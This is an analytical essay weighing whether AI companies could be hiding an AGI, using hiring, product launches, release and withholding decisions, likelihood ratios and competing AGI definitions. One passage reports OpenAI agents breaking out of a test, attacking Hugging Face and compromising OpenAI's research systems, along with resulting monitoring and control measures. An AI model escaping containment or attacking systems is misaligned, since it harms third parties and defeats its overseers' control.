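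One of two replies Patel considered is that companies train these skills as a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make AI learn properly. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had worked on for decades without success. He also pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so training models to make them suggests that companies expect their models to stay poor at learning on the job.

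The other reply is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepted this for common tools like browsers. But most jobs depend on many small skills that are specific to one workplace. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. A company could train a model to do this, but it wouldn't be worth building a new training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

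This argument gives more reason to doubt that a company already has an AGI than to doubt that it will soon build one. Suppose teaching a model to make good slides costs $10 million and brings in an extra $5 million a month. The training pays for itself in two months, so it makes sense even if the company expects to have an AGI in a year. If the company already had an AGI that could learn the skill from a few corrections, it would need the training only for a weaker model that it sold to the public. But it might well want such a model, since secrecy and competition could lead it to keep its AGI private.

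Patel has since changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The speed at which AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics impressed him, and he thinks AI research has a similar supply of well-defined problems whose results a computer can measure. But he still thinks current models learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

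So Patel kept his complaint about the models but gave up part of what he inferred from it. Training models on Excel still suggests that the companies don't have an AGI in his sense, but it is poor evidence about how soon AI could take over AI research.

### Still hiring

A similar argument applies to staff. If a company could run an AI that matched a researcher for less than a researcher's salary, it would presumably stop hiring researchers. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said he had submitted 22 sets of changes to the company's code in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, also claimed to have stopped writing code. Yet Cherny maintained that software engineers mattered more than ever, which led someone on X to ask why companies would still need them.

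According to ITPro, Cherny answered that the present state of the profession is different from "what's next". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. By October, OpenAI's agents still finished only about a third of the company's four- to eight-hour research tasks without help, so people had plenty left to do.

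Automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. In the earlier example, a researcher gets 3.3 times as much done because AI speeds up 80% of the work. If the extra projects are worth as much as the old ones, hiring another researcher now brings the company 3.3 times as much as before. With a fixed supply of chips and the earlier one-third weight for labour, the figure falls to about 1.5, but the company still has more reason to hire than it did before.

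But if AI learns to do the last 20% as well, another person adds no more than another copy of the AI would. If a copy costs $50,000 a year to run, including its share of experiments, the company has no reason to pay someone $500,000 for the same work. Continued hiring is therefore evidence against AI having fully replaced researchers, but it is compatible with a large speed-up. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's use of AI.

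Automation can also create shortages elsewhere in a company. Anthropic's head of growth says it can't hire enough product managers, the people who decide what a product should do, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI will kill more than 50%*. We would expect this shortage if faster coding has made deciding what to code the slow step. The shortage is also better evidence than ordinary recruitment that Anthropic has no AGI, because product management is largely intellectual work and an AGI could presumably do much of it.

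A company with an AGI might still hire researchers to supervise it and take responsibility for its work, or to stop talented people from joining a rival. If it was keeping the AGI secret, it might also keep hiring because a sudden stop would be a clue. These reasons could explain a year of normal hiring, but they become less convincing if the company keeps adding thousands of people to do work it could automate cheaply.

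### What the leaders believe

Newport's argument is about what OpenAI's leaders believed. Even if he is right, they could have been wrong about their own technology. A company learns what a model can do by testing it, and it can miss an ability by giving the model the wrong tools, too little time or tasks that are too easy. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says that OpenAI never wants to "underestimate the AI" again, which implies that it has done so before. Leaders can also overestimate their models. Griffin writes that Altman had hinted at AGI before GPT-5 was released, and that the model then disappointed many people.

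OpenAI later came close to testing whether a company that believed it had an AGI would keep selling ordinary products. On 3 September 2026, three days after celebrating its advertising revenue, it announced that it was releasing GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI and thought it "might be about this model". OpenAI planned to offer Astra to ChatGPT subscribers within days.

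OpenAI went on selling subscriptions and advertisements while its president, Brockman, believed it had an AGI. If he was right, a company with an AGI was behaving like an ordinary company. Even if he was wrong, Newport seems to have been too confident about what leaders who believed in their technology would do.

However, Brockman may not have meant much by AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term had lost its role in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so using it no longer had the same legal consequences, and Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Newport had in mind leaders who expected their technology to take over much of the economy very soon, and Brockman's remark doesn't show that such leaders would also sell advertisements.

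### How much a sign should change our minds

The evidence so far is all uncertain, but some of it is much weaker than the rest. A likelihood ratio makes the difference precise. It measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that a company has an AGI it hasn't revealed:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the sign with an AGI / probability of the sign without one)

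Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a company has a hidden AGI, and the company then launches an ordinary product. A company without an AGI would do this with a probability of 0.8. A company with one would be less likely to, but it might need money or want to avoid suspicion, so we give it a probability of 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Among 10,000 companies in this position, 500 would have a hidden AGI, and 200 of those would launch the product. The other 9,500 would have none, and 7,600 of them would launch it. So 200 of the 7,800 companies that launch the product, or about 2.6%, would have an AGI. The launch roughly halves the probability of a hidden AGI from 5%, but we were already 95% confident that there was none.

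Another sign might have a probability of only 0.05 at a company with an AGI and 0.8 at a company without one. Then 25 of the 500 companies with an AGI would show it, along with 7,600 of the others, so the probability that a company showing it has an AGI falls to 25/7,625, or about 0.3%. Both signs are equally common among companies without an AGI, so we can't judge a sign's strength from that frequency alone. We also need to know how often companies with an AGI would show it.

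Several weak signs don't necessarily add up to a strong one. If we treated five product launches as independent, we would multiply by 0.5 five times and end up below 0.2%. But suppose half of all companies with an AGI keep an ordinary product business, and these companies launch products just as often as companies without an AGI. We learn from the first launch that this company has kept its product business, but we learn nothing more from the next four, so the probability stays at 2.6%. Sora, Atlas and advertising are probably related in this way, since all three reflect OpenAI's decision to be a large consumer company.

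Mistaken leaders weaken strong signs most of all. Suppose one company in four with an AGI fails to recognise what it has, and so behaves as if it had none. The strong sign's probability with an AGI is then

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.24

and the 5% falls only to about 1.5%, instead of 0.3%. Even a sign that leaders who knew about an AGI would never give couldn't lower it below about 1.3%.

### Which signs are strong?

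With rough guesses for the probabilities, and leaving mistaken leaders aside, the signs compare as follows:

| Sign | Probability with a hidden AGI | Probability without one | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a consumer product | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6% |
| Hiring researchers for another year | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.7% |
| Paying to train models on office skills | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Years of large-scale hiring for work an AGI could do cheaply | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3% |

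A company with an AGI would abandon its customers only under fairly unusual conditions. Someone who expects it to do so would choose a much lower number than 0.4 for the product launch. The figure for office skills depends on the definition of AGI. It is reasonable under Patel's definition, which requires learning on the job. But if an AGI only has to match people at most intellectual work, a company might build one by training it on thousands of separate skills, and paying for that training would be little evidence that the company has no AGI.

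If a company were still hiring researchers in large numbers in 2029, that would be strong evidence that it had no AGI in 2026, because an AGI would have made years of that hiring unnecessary. It would be much weaker evidence about 2029, since the company could have built an AGI a few months earlier. If a company let itself go bankrupt, that would also be strong evidence that it had no AGI, though no frontier company has done so. An AGI should be worth a great deal to a buyer or lender even if the company couldn't sell access to it.

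None of the commercial behaviour behind the 2025 debate has a likelihood ratio near 0.05/0.8. OpenAI's October figures for its own agents probably come closer. If its researchers had an AGI, they would be unlikely to use agents that needed help with most day-long tasks, unless the company was hiding the AGI from them too.

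## What does releasing or withholding a model reveal about its capability?

A company's decision to release or withhold a model depends partly on the model's capability, but also on the harm that criminals could do with it, the cost of running it, the supply of chips, the law, competition and publicity. When a company withholds a model, some people suspect that it is extraordinarily powerful and perhaps an AGI. When a company sells its best model to the public, others conclude that the model can't be an AGI, because the owner of an AGI would keep it for research. Both inferences assume that release depends mainly on capability.

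### Why capability doesn't settle the decision

Suppose a company estimates what it would gain by releasing a model for a year:

value of release = revenue − running costs − cost of misuse − help to rivals

Here are three invented models, the last of them with and without safeguards, in billions of dollars:

| Model | Revenue | Running costs | Misuse | Help to rivals | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
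| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slightly better but very costly to run | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Much more capable | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Much more capable, with safeguards | 5.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |

Suppose a company withholds one model because it is costly and would lose money, and a second, much more capable model because it is dangerous. An outsider who saw only these decisions couldn't tell which model was more capable. The company releases the second model once it has safeguards that prevent most misuse and put off only a few customers, although the underlying model hasn't changed.

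Anthropic had to consider most of these things when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It added filters against misuse and tried to stop rivals from distilling the model. It expected very high demand, so it planned to include the model in subscription plans for only two weeks, then charge subscribers separately for it until the company had enough computing capacity.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it released the model then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. A company about to sell shares would also want a strong new product, but there is no direct evidence that this affected the date.

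### Seven release decisions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all kept models or AI tools from the public for a time:

| System | What existed, and when | When outsiders got access | Reason given for holding back | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text generator, announced February 2019 | Smallest version at once, full version in November 2019 | Possible misuse | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
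| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | February 2023 through Bing, March 2023 under its own name | Safety testing | Microsoft had been using it in Bing before the announcement |
| AlphaEvolve | In use at Google for about a year before May 2025 | Selected users, after the announcement | No danger cited | It had already helped to train Gemini |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Not for "many months", OpenAI said | Experimental research | Rivals matched the score within months |
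| Claude Mythos Preview | In use at Anthropic from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners on 7 April, a public model of the same class on 9 June | Hacking ability | Large advance in exploiting software flaws, unclear advance in finding them |
| GPT-6 Astra | In experiments at OpenAI by July 2026 | Selected organisations first, from 3 September | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI gave it that rating and released it |
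| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders at once, paying customers on 10 November | Improving safeguards | It scored one point above its nearest rival |

A withheld model need not be close to AGI, as GPT-2 shows. It could write a convincing paragraph but soon became incoherent, and OpenAI still held back the full version over "safety and security concerns". kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) recalls that phrase when comparing GPT-2 with Mythos. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and by August 2019 two graduate students had built their own full-sized copy.

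In the winter of 2022–23, anyone who judged OpenAI's best technology by its newest product would have made the opposite mistake and underestimated it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by the time it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth, though other researchers have disputed GPT-4's exact rank.

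AlphaEvolve is the clearest early example of a company privately using AI to improve AI. It uses Gemini models to generate changes to a program, tests the results automatically, keeps the best versions and repeats the process. Google announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It had also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, and Google had been using that method for over a year. A company can therefore privately use AI to help build its successor for a long time without having an AGI. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answers, and it is a system built around Gemini models rather than a secret, more capable model.

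In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That score was high enough for a gold medal. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was a different model, so a company's newest public model isn't always its best at everything. OpenAI's lead in mathematics was short-lived, though. Google reported the same score within days, and in November the Chinese company DeepSeek published a gold-medal-level model that anyone could download.

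### Withheld for one dangerous skill

Anthropic says it decided not to sell Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking ability. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, states that Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without help. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. It chose this restriction using its own judgement, as its safety policy didn't require it.

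Mythos was much less impressive in other areas. Biology experts found that it tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling which ones were feasible. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos couldn't speed up AI research enough to make two years of progress in one, though the company was less confident of this than for any earlier model. These are Anthropic's own judgements, but they describe a model with one exceptional and dangerous skill rather than one that matched people across most intellectual work.

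Some people suspected that the announcement was a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quotes a critic who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Marcus thinks that Mythos probably isn't an AGI, but that AI can cause harm without being one.

Outsiders have since checked part of Anthropic's account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early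 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that extra spending might explain much of the increase, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

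An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the evidence of a jump in capability is strongest for exploiting flaws. So Anthropic had a real reason for caution, even if it also welcomed the attention.

### The same capability, on sale

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Public access therefore widened without a drop in capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made wider access conditional on building good enough safeguards.

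The safeguards are separate AI systems that screen requests. When they detect a risky request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. More than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. A company could sell an AGI in the same way, by blocking only a few dangerous subjects.

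The uses a company blocks may reveal more about a model's capability than whether the company releases it. A company trying to keep an AGI's research ability to itself would presumably stop customers from using it to develop AI. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 covered attempts to copy the model but not AI research in general, and METR's participants later used it to speed up the training of a model. This suggests Anthropic didn't think Fable 5's help with AI research was too valuable to sell, though it doesn't rule out a better model inside the company.

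Price isn't a reliable guide to capability either. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Carbon's standard prices started at $2 and $10 when Google opened it to paying customers in November. Google planned to double those prices in December, which would still leave them at less than half of Fable 5's launch price. Yet Carbon had recently taken first place on a broad index of AI ability.

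### When a government decides

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it and Mythos 5 from every customer because the US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, this method revealed a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find.

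Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for all of them. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned the next day.

Anthropic suddenly withdrew its best public model because it was ordered to, over its own objections, not because it had discovered something extraordinary in the model. The order reflected officials' worries about what the model could do in the wrong hands, but the model's capabilities didn't change when access to it changed during June.

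### How much withholding should change our minds

By late 2026, the leading American companies often gave a new model to selected users first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google at first gave it only to selected cyber defenders, while the company collected feedback and improved the safeguards. Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, so Google was withholding a model only slightly ahead of its rivals' on this measure. Thirteen days after introducing Carbon, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

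Suppose we again start with a 5% chance that a company has a hidden AGI, and then learn that it is withholding its best model. A company with an AGI might do this with a probability of 0.8, and one without an AGI with a probability of 0.3. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and the chance of an AGI becomes

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.04 / 0.325 ≈ 12%

Withholding more than doubles the probability that the company has AGI, but the company is still much more likely not to have it. And 0.3 is probably too low for the short, restricted launches that became common in 2026. If nearly every company first gives a strong model to selected users, we learn very little when one of them does so.

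A company's stated reason for withholding a model also matters. If the company cites the model's hacking ability and lets outsiders confirm it, we can explain the decision without assuming the model is an AGI. It would be more surprising if a company withheld a model for a year without giving a specific reason, after its rivals had safely released similar ones. Even then, the model might just be too expensive to run.

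### How long could a company hide a better model?

A company that releases its models soon after it starts using them can't be very far ahead of what the public sees. OpenAI first deployed GPT-4, unannounced, in Bing about six months after training ended. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before giving it to selected partners, and the public got a model of the same class after 15 weeks. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra by 20 July 2026 and released it to selected organisations on 3 September, so that gap was at least six weeks.

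These few cases suggest a typical gap of six weeks to seven months for a new general-purpose model, with three or four months as a reasonable middle guess. The starting points differ between cases because companies rarely publish the date when staff first use a model. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by Stix and colleagues, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

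We can estimate roughly how much capability such a gap could hide. Anthropic's figure for the length of task that models can complete reliably is a doubling every four months. If that pace holds, then

length of task for the hidden model / length for the public model = 2^(gap in months / 4)

| Gap | Hidden model's tasks compared with the public model's |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times as long |
| 15 weeks | 1.8 times as long |
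| 7 months | 3.4 times as long |

If the best public model could reliably do a day's work, a model seven months ahead could do a little over three days' work. That lead would be valuable, but the more advanced model would be an AGI only if the public model was already close to being one.

Even the 15-week figure probably overstates how long Anthropic alone had Mythos's full capability, because the model was still improving while staff used it. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better.

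Leaks can also reveal a model that a company is withholding. A data leak led Fortune to report the existence of Mythos in March, at most five weeks after staff began using it widely. Anthropic surveyed its researchers that month, so the fourfold uplift they reported was from a model the company had not yet announced.

However, a calculation based on past releases could fail in the case that matters most here, where an AGI has greatly accelerated research. A gap of a few months could then hide far more progress than it does now. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, a seven-month gap would mean tasks 128 times as long. The historical gaps also leave out any model that a company never released or announced, so they are a good guide only to companies that are still releasing their best models.

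### Companies restrict internal use too

In 2026, safety and law limited internal use of models as well as public release. Before making Mythos Preview widely available to its staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done such a check. The government's order in June also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

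OpenAI imposed much stricter limits on itself. In July, a group of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

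By then OpenAI had also restricted Astra. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI required work with Astra to take place in more secure computing environments, and much of that work stopped until it could be moved. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors.

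In the week after the new limits, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that other models had previously received about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models, because their gain was equal to about 50% of the Astra-class models' original amount (0.85 × 59.2%) and 17.2% of their own.

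Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of this computing power before the August limits. OpenAI then cut the share going to its most capable models by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2%, so someone who could see only the total would hardly have noticed the cut. The figures cover one week and one kind of work, and most of the Astra experiments in the preceding weeks tested the new safeguards, so they don't show how much Astra normally contributed to research.

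These restrictions make modest internal use weaker evidence of modest capability, since a company might use its best model less because it is so capable. But OpenAI could switch to other models with little loss because they were still useful for much of the same work. If a company had an AGI far better than its other models, it would lose much more by leaving it idle, and rivals might catch up in the meantime. Competition has already affected such decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

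OpenAI began giving outsiders access to Astra less than four weeks after imposing limits on it, even though it was the first model the company had rated as a critical hacking risk (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Future limits might last longer. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, a company could have an AGI and still use it sparingly for research until the company found a way to supervise it.

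## Would a system that automates AI research be an AGI?

An AI that could do all of a frontier company's research might still be a poor lawyer, and one that could do most people's jobs might still be poor at AI research. The argument from ordinary behaviour leaves out both possibilities because it relies on the assumption that anything worth calling an AGI would be good at AI research. If either kind of AI is possible, how well AI does research is also much weaker evidence about AGI.

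### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of capability that they treat as one in their main model. Narrow capability helps an AI find better algorithms, and broad capability makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capability helps to find the next algorithm. AI progress could therefore accelerate without producing an AI that can sell insurance or diagnose patients.

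Whether broad capability keeps up depends on how much it gains from each improvement in algorithms:

growth in broad capability = pass-through × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Suppose the research loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and each doubling of efficiency makes algorithms improve 15% faster but cuts the pass-through by 19%. The growth rate of broad capability is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93 with each doubling. After ten doublings, the company's researchers would see algorithms improving four times as fast, but the pass-through would be about an eighth of what it was, so many of the company's customers would see broad capability improving at about half its original pace.

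Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall because of a lack of data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so today's methods might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms. Other practical work may require data that those methods don't provide. An agent can find out within hours whether a change made a small model train faster, but it may take a year to learn whether a marketing plan worked.

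The same difference exists within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, which is easy to check, than with finding better architectures (the basic designs of neural networks), which is harder to check.

A clean division between narrow and broad capability is a strong simplification. An AI that is good at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers too. Rapid progress in those fields would affect the economy, and some of it might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

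AI in 2026 was very uneven in roughly this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026). But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still won't call GPT-6 an AGI, describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one anecdote, but a system that automated AI research could plausibly have the same weakness.

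### Could it build what it lacks?

One reply is that AI research already requires many general skills. A researcher reads papers, does mathematics, debugs software, argues for a share of the lab's chips, plans months ahead and decides whether to believe a surprising result. Erdil and Barnett made a similar point about medical scientists. An AI that did everything an AI researcher does might need only specialist knowledge to do other office jobs.

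This is plausible for people, who usually carry their general skills from one job to another. It is less certain for an AI that has practised on millions of research tasks. It might judge experiments well because it has seen so many, and that experience wouldn't necessarily help it judge a witness or a business partner.

A better reply is that the system could build an AGI even if it wasn't one itself. If the company wanted a model that was good at law, the system could collect legal documents, design practice tasks, train the model, test it and try again. Human researchers already do this without being lawyers.

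AI researchers get a lot of help from lawyers, doctors and other experts, whom AI companies pay to write good examples and grade the models' answers. An automated researcher might need the same help, so it could replace every researcher at an AI company and still depend on people in other professions.

How quickly the system could fill the gaps in its abilities would also depend on how long it had to wait for results. If each test takes an hour, it can run 8,760 tests in a year, one after another. If it has to run a shop for four months to find out whether its business judgement has improved, it can run only three tests in a year. Running a thousand shops at once would produce much more data, but each round would still take four months. A simulated shop would be faster, though the system would have to check the simulation against real shops.

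Most office work probably falls between these cases, because many tasks take days and an expert can grade the result soon afterwards. A company with a fully automated researcher might therefore build an AGI fairly soon, but it wouldn't have one yet. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions of the term, mentions the possibility that systems short of AGI will automate much of AI research and so bring AGI closer.

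### An AGI that is a mediocre researcher

AGI could also come before automated AI research. A system could match people at most intellectual work and still be bad at a few jobs, such as AI research, which is a very small part of the economy. If 10,000 frontier researchers earned $1 million each, their total pay would be $10 billion, less than 0.1% of American wages and salaries.

Such an AI seems more likely to be an average researcher than a useless one. Matching people at a job usually means doing it as well as a typical professional, but progress in AI may depend heavily on a few people with unusually good research taste. The best models can still barely tell a better research proposal from a worse one. An AI could have this weakness and still do well in accounting or customer service, where people rarely have to decide whether an untested idea is worth running on thousands of computer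 chips.

Running many copies of an AI system wouldn't necessarily make up for poor taste in choosing experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year. If the best researchers choose ideas that work one time in five, the company gets 20 successes. If average researchers choose ideas that work one time in twenty, it gets five, however many of them it has. Extra copies of a system with average taste could still write code, monitor experiments and run small tests to screen out bad ideas. But the company would want to keep its best human researchers to choose the large experiments.

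This weakens the argument from ordinary behaviour. If an AGI only has to match people at most intellectual work, it may do AI research no better than an average researcher. Its owner would gain most by using it for research only if it could greatly speed up the company's progress. The owner of an AGI that was mediocre at research but excellent at accounting might sensibly sell its services to businesses.

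OpenAI's public target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but Brockman believed in September 2026 that the company had reached AGI. If he is right, OpenAI has an AGI that can't yet automate AI research.

### Three definitions, three verdicts

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for AI that could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, but few people noticed. According to Huxiu, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term a few years afterwards for a book that he and other researchers were planning, and this time it spread.

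Definitions of AGI have since multiplied. METR cites some that depend on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including difficult projects that take months.

The choice matters for a hypothetical system that can do everything a frontier company's researchers do, as well as the best of them and without help. It understands text, pictures and speech, and has the general knowledge of a well-educated adult. But nobody has trained it for other professions, so it does most of them about as well as an untrained newcomer.

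OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The imaginary system is highly autonomous, but it outperforms people only at AI research and perhaps at related work such as programming. That is far from most economically valuable work, so it isn't an AGI under the charter.

The charter's definition is also stricter than it may seem, because it doesn't exclude physical work. Suppose physical work accounts for 40% of the value of all work. An AI that could work only through a computer would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining 60% to pass half of the total.

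Google DeepMind's definition, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, has five levels. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. At the lowest level, "Emerging", an AGI is about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI has to match at least the median skilled adult at most such tasks, and a "Superhuman" AGI, the highest level, outperforms everyone.

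The imaginary system would be near the top of the scale as a narrow system for AI research, but as a general system it would only be an Emerging AGI, the category in which Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in 2023. Calling it simply "an AGI under DeepMind's definition" would be correct but would leave out most of what people want to know.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this with methods psychologists use to measure human intelligence. The test covers ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory, vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience.

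The imaginary system might do its research by writing notes for itself and rereading them, without forming lasting memories. If it got full marks for everything else, it would score 90% and fall just short of AGI. If it could also form lasting memories, it would score 100% and be an AGI. It would still be bad at law and medicine, but so are most well-educated adults who haven't trained in them.

| Definition | Is the imaginary system an AGI? | What would change the answer? |
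|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes, but only at the lowest level | Matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks would make it "Competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not quite, at 90% | Forming lasting memories |

Hendrycks and colleagues also use the term "Recursive AI" for an AI that can carry out the whole of AI research and produce much more advanced systems without human input, and they treat it as a separate idea from AGI. This seems sensible, because the imaginary system could have enormous consequences whichever of the three answers we accept, and we could know that a company had "an AGI" without knowing whether the AGI could build its own successor.

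### Who says AGI has arrived?

Several AI industry leaders said in August and September 2026 that AGI had arrived or would arrive soon. They know a lot about the technology, but they also have money at stake.

Greg Brockman made the best-known claim that AGI had arrived on 3 September, when OpenAI launched Astra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra an AGI, but *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI was about to sell the model to its subscribers, so it benefited from the headlines either way.

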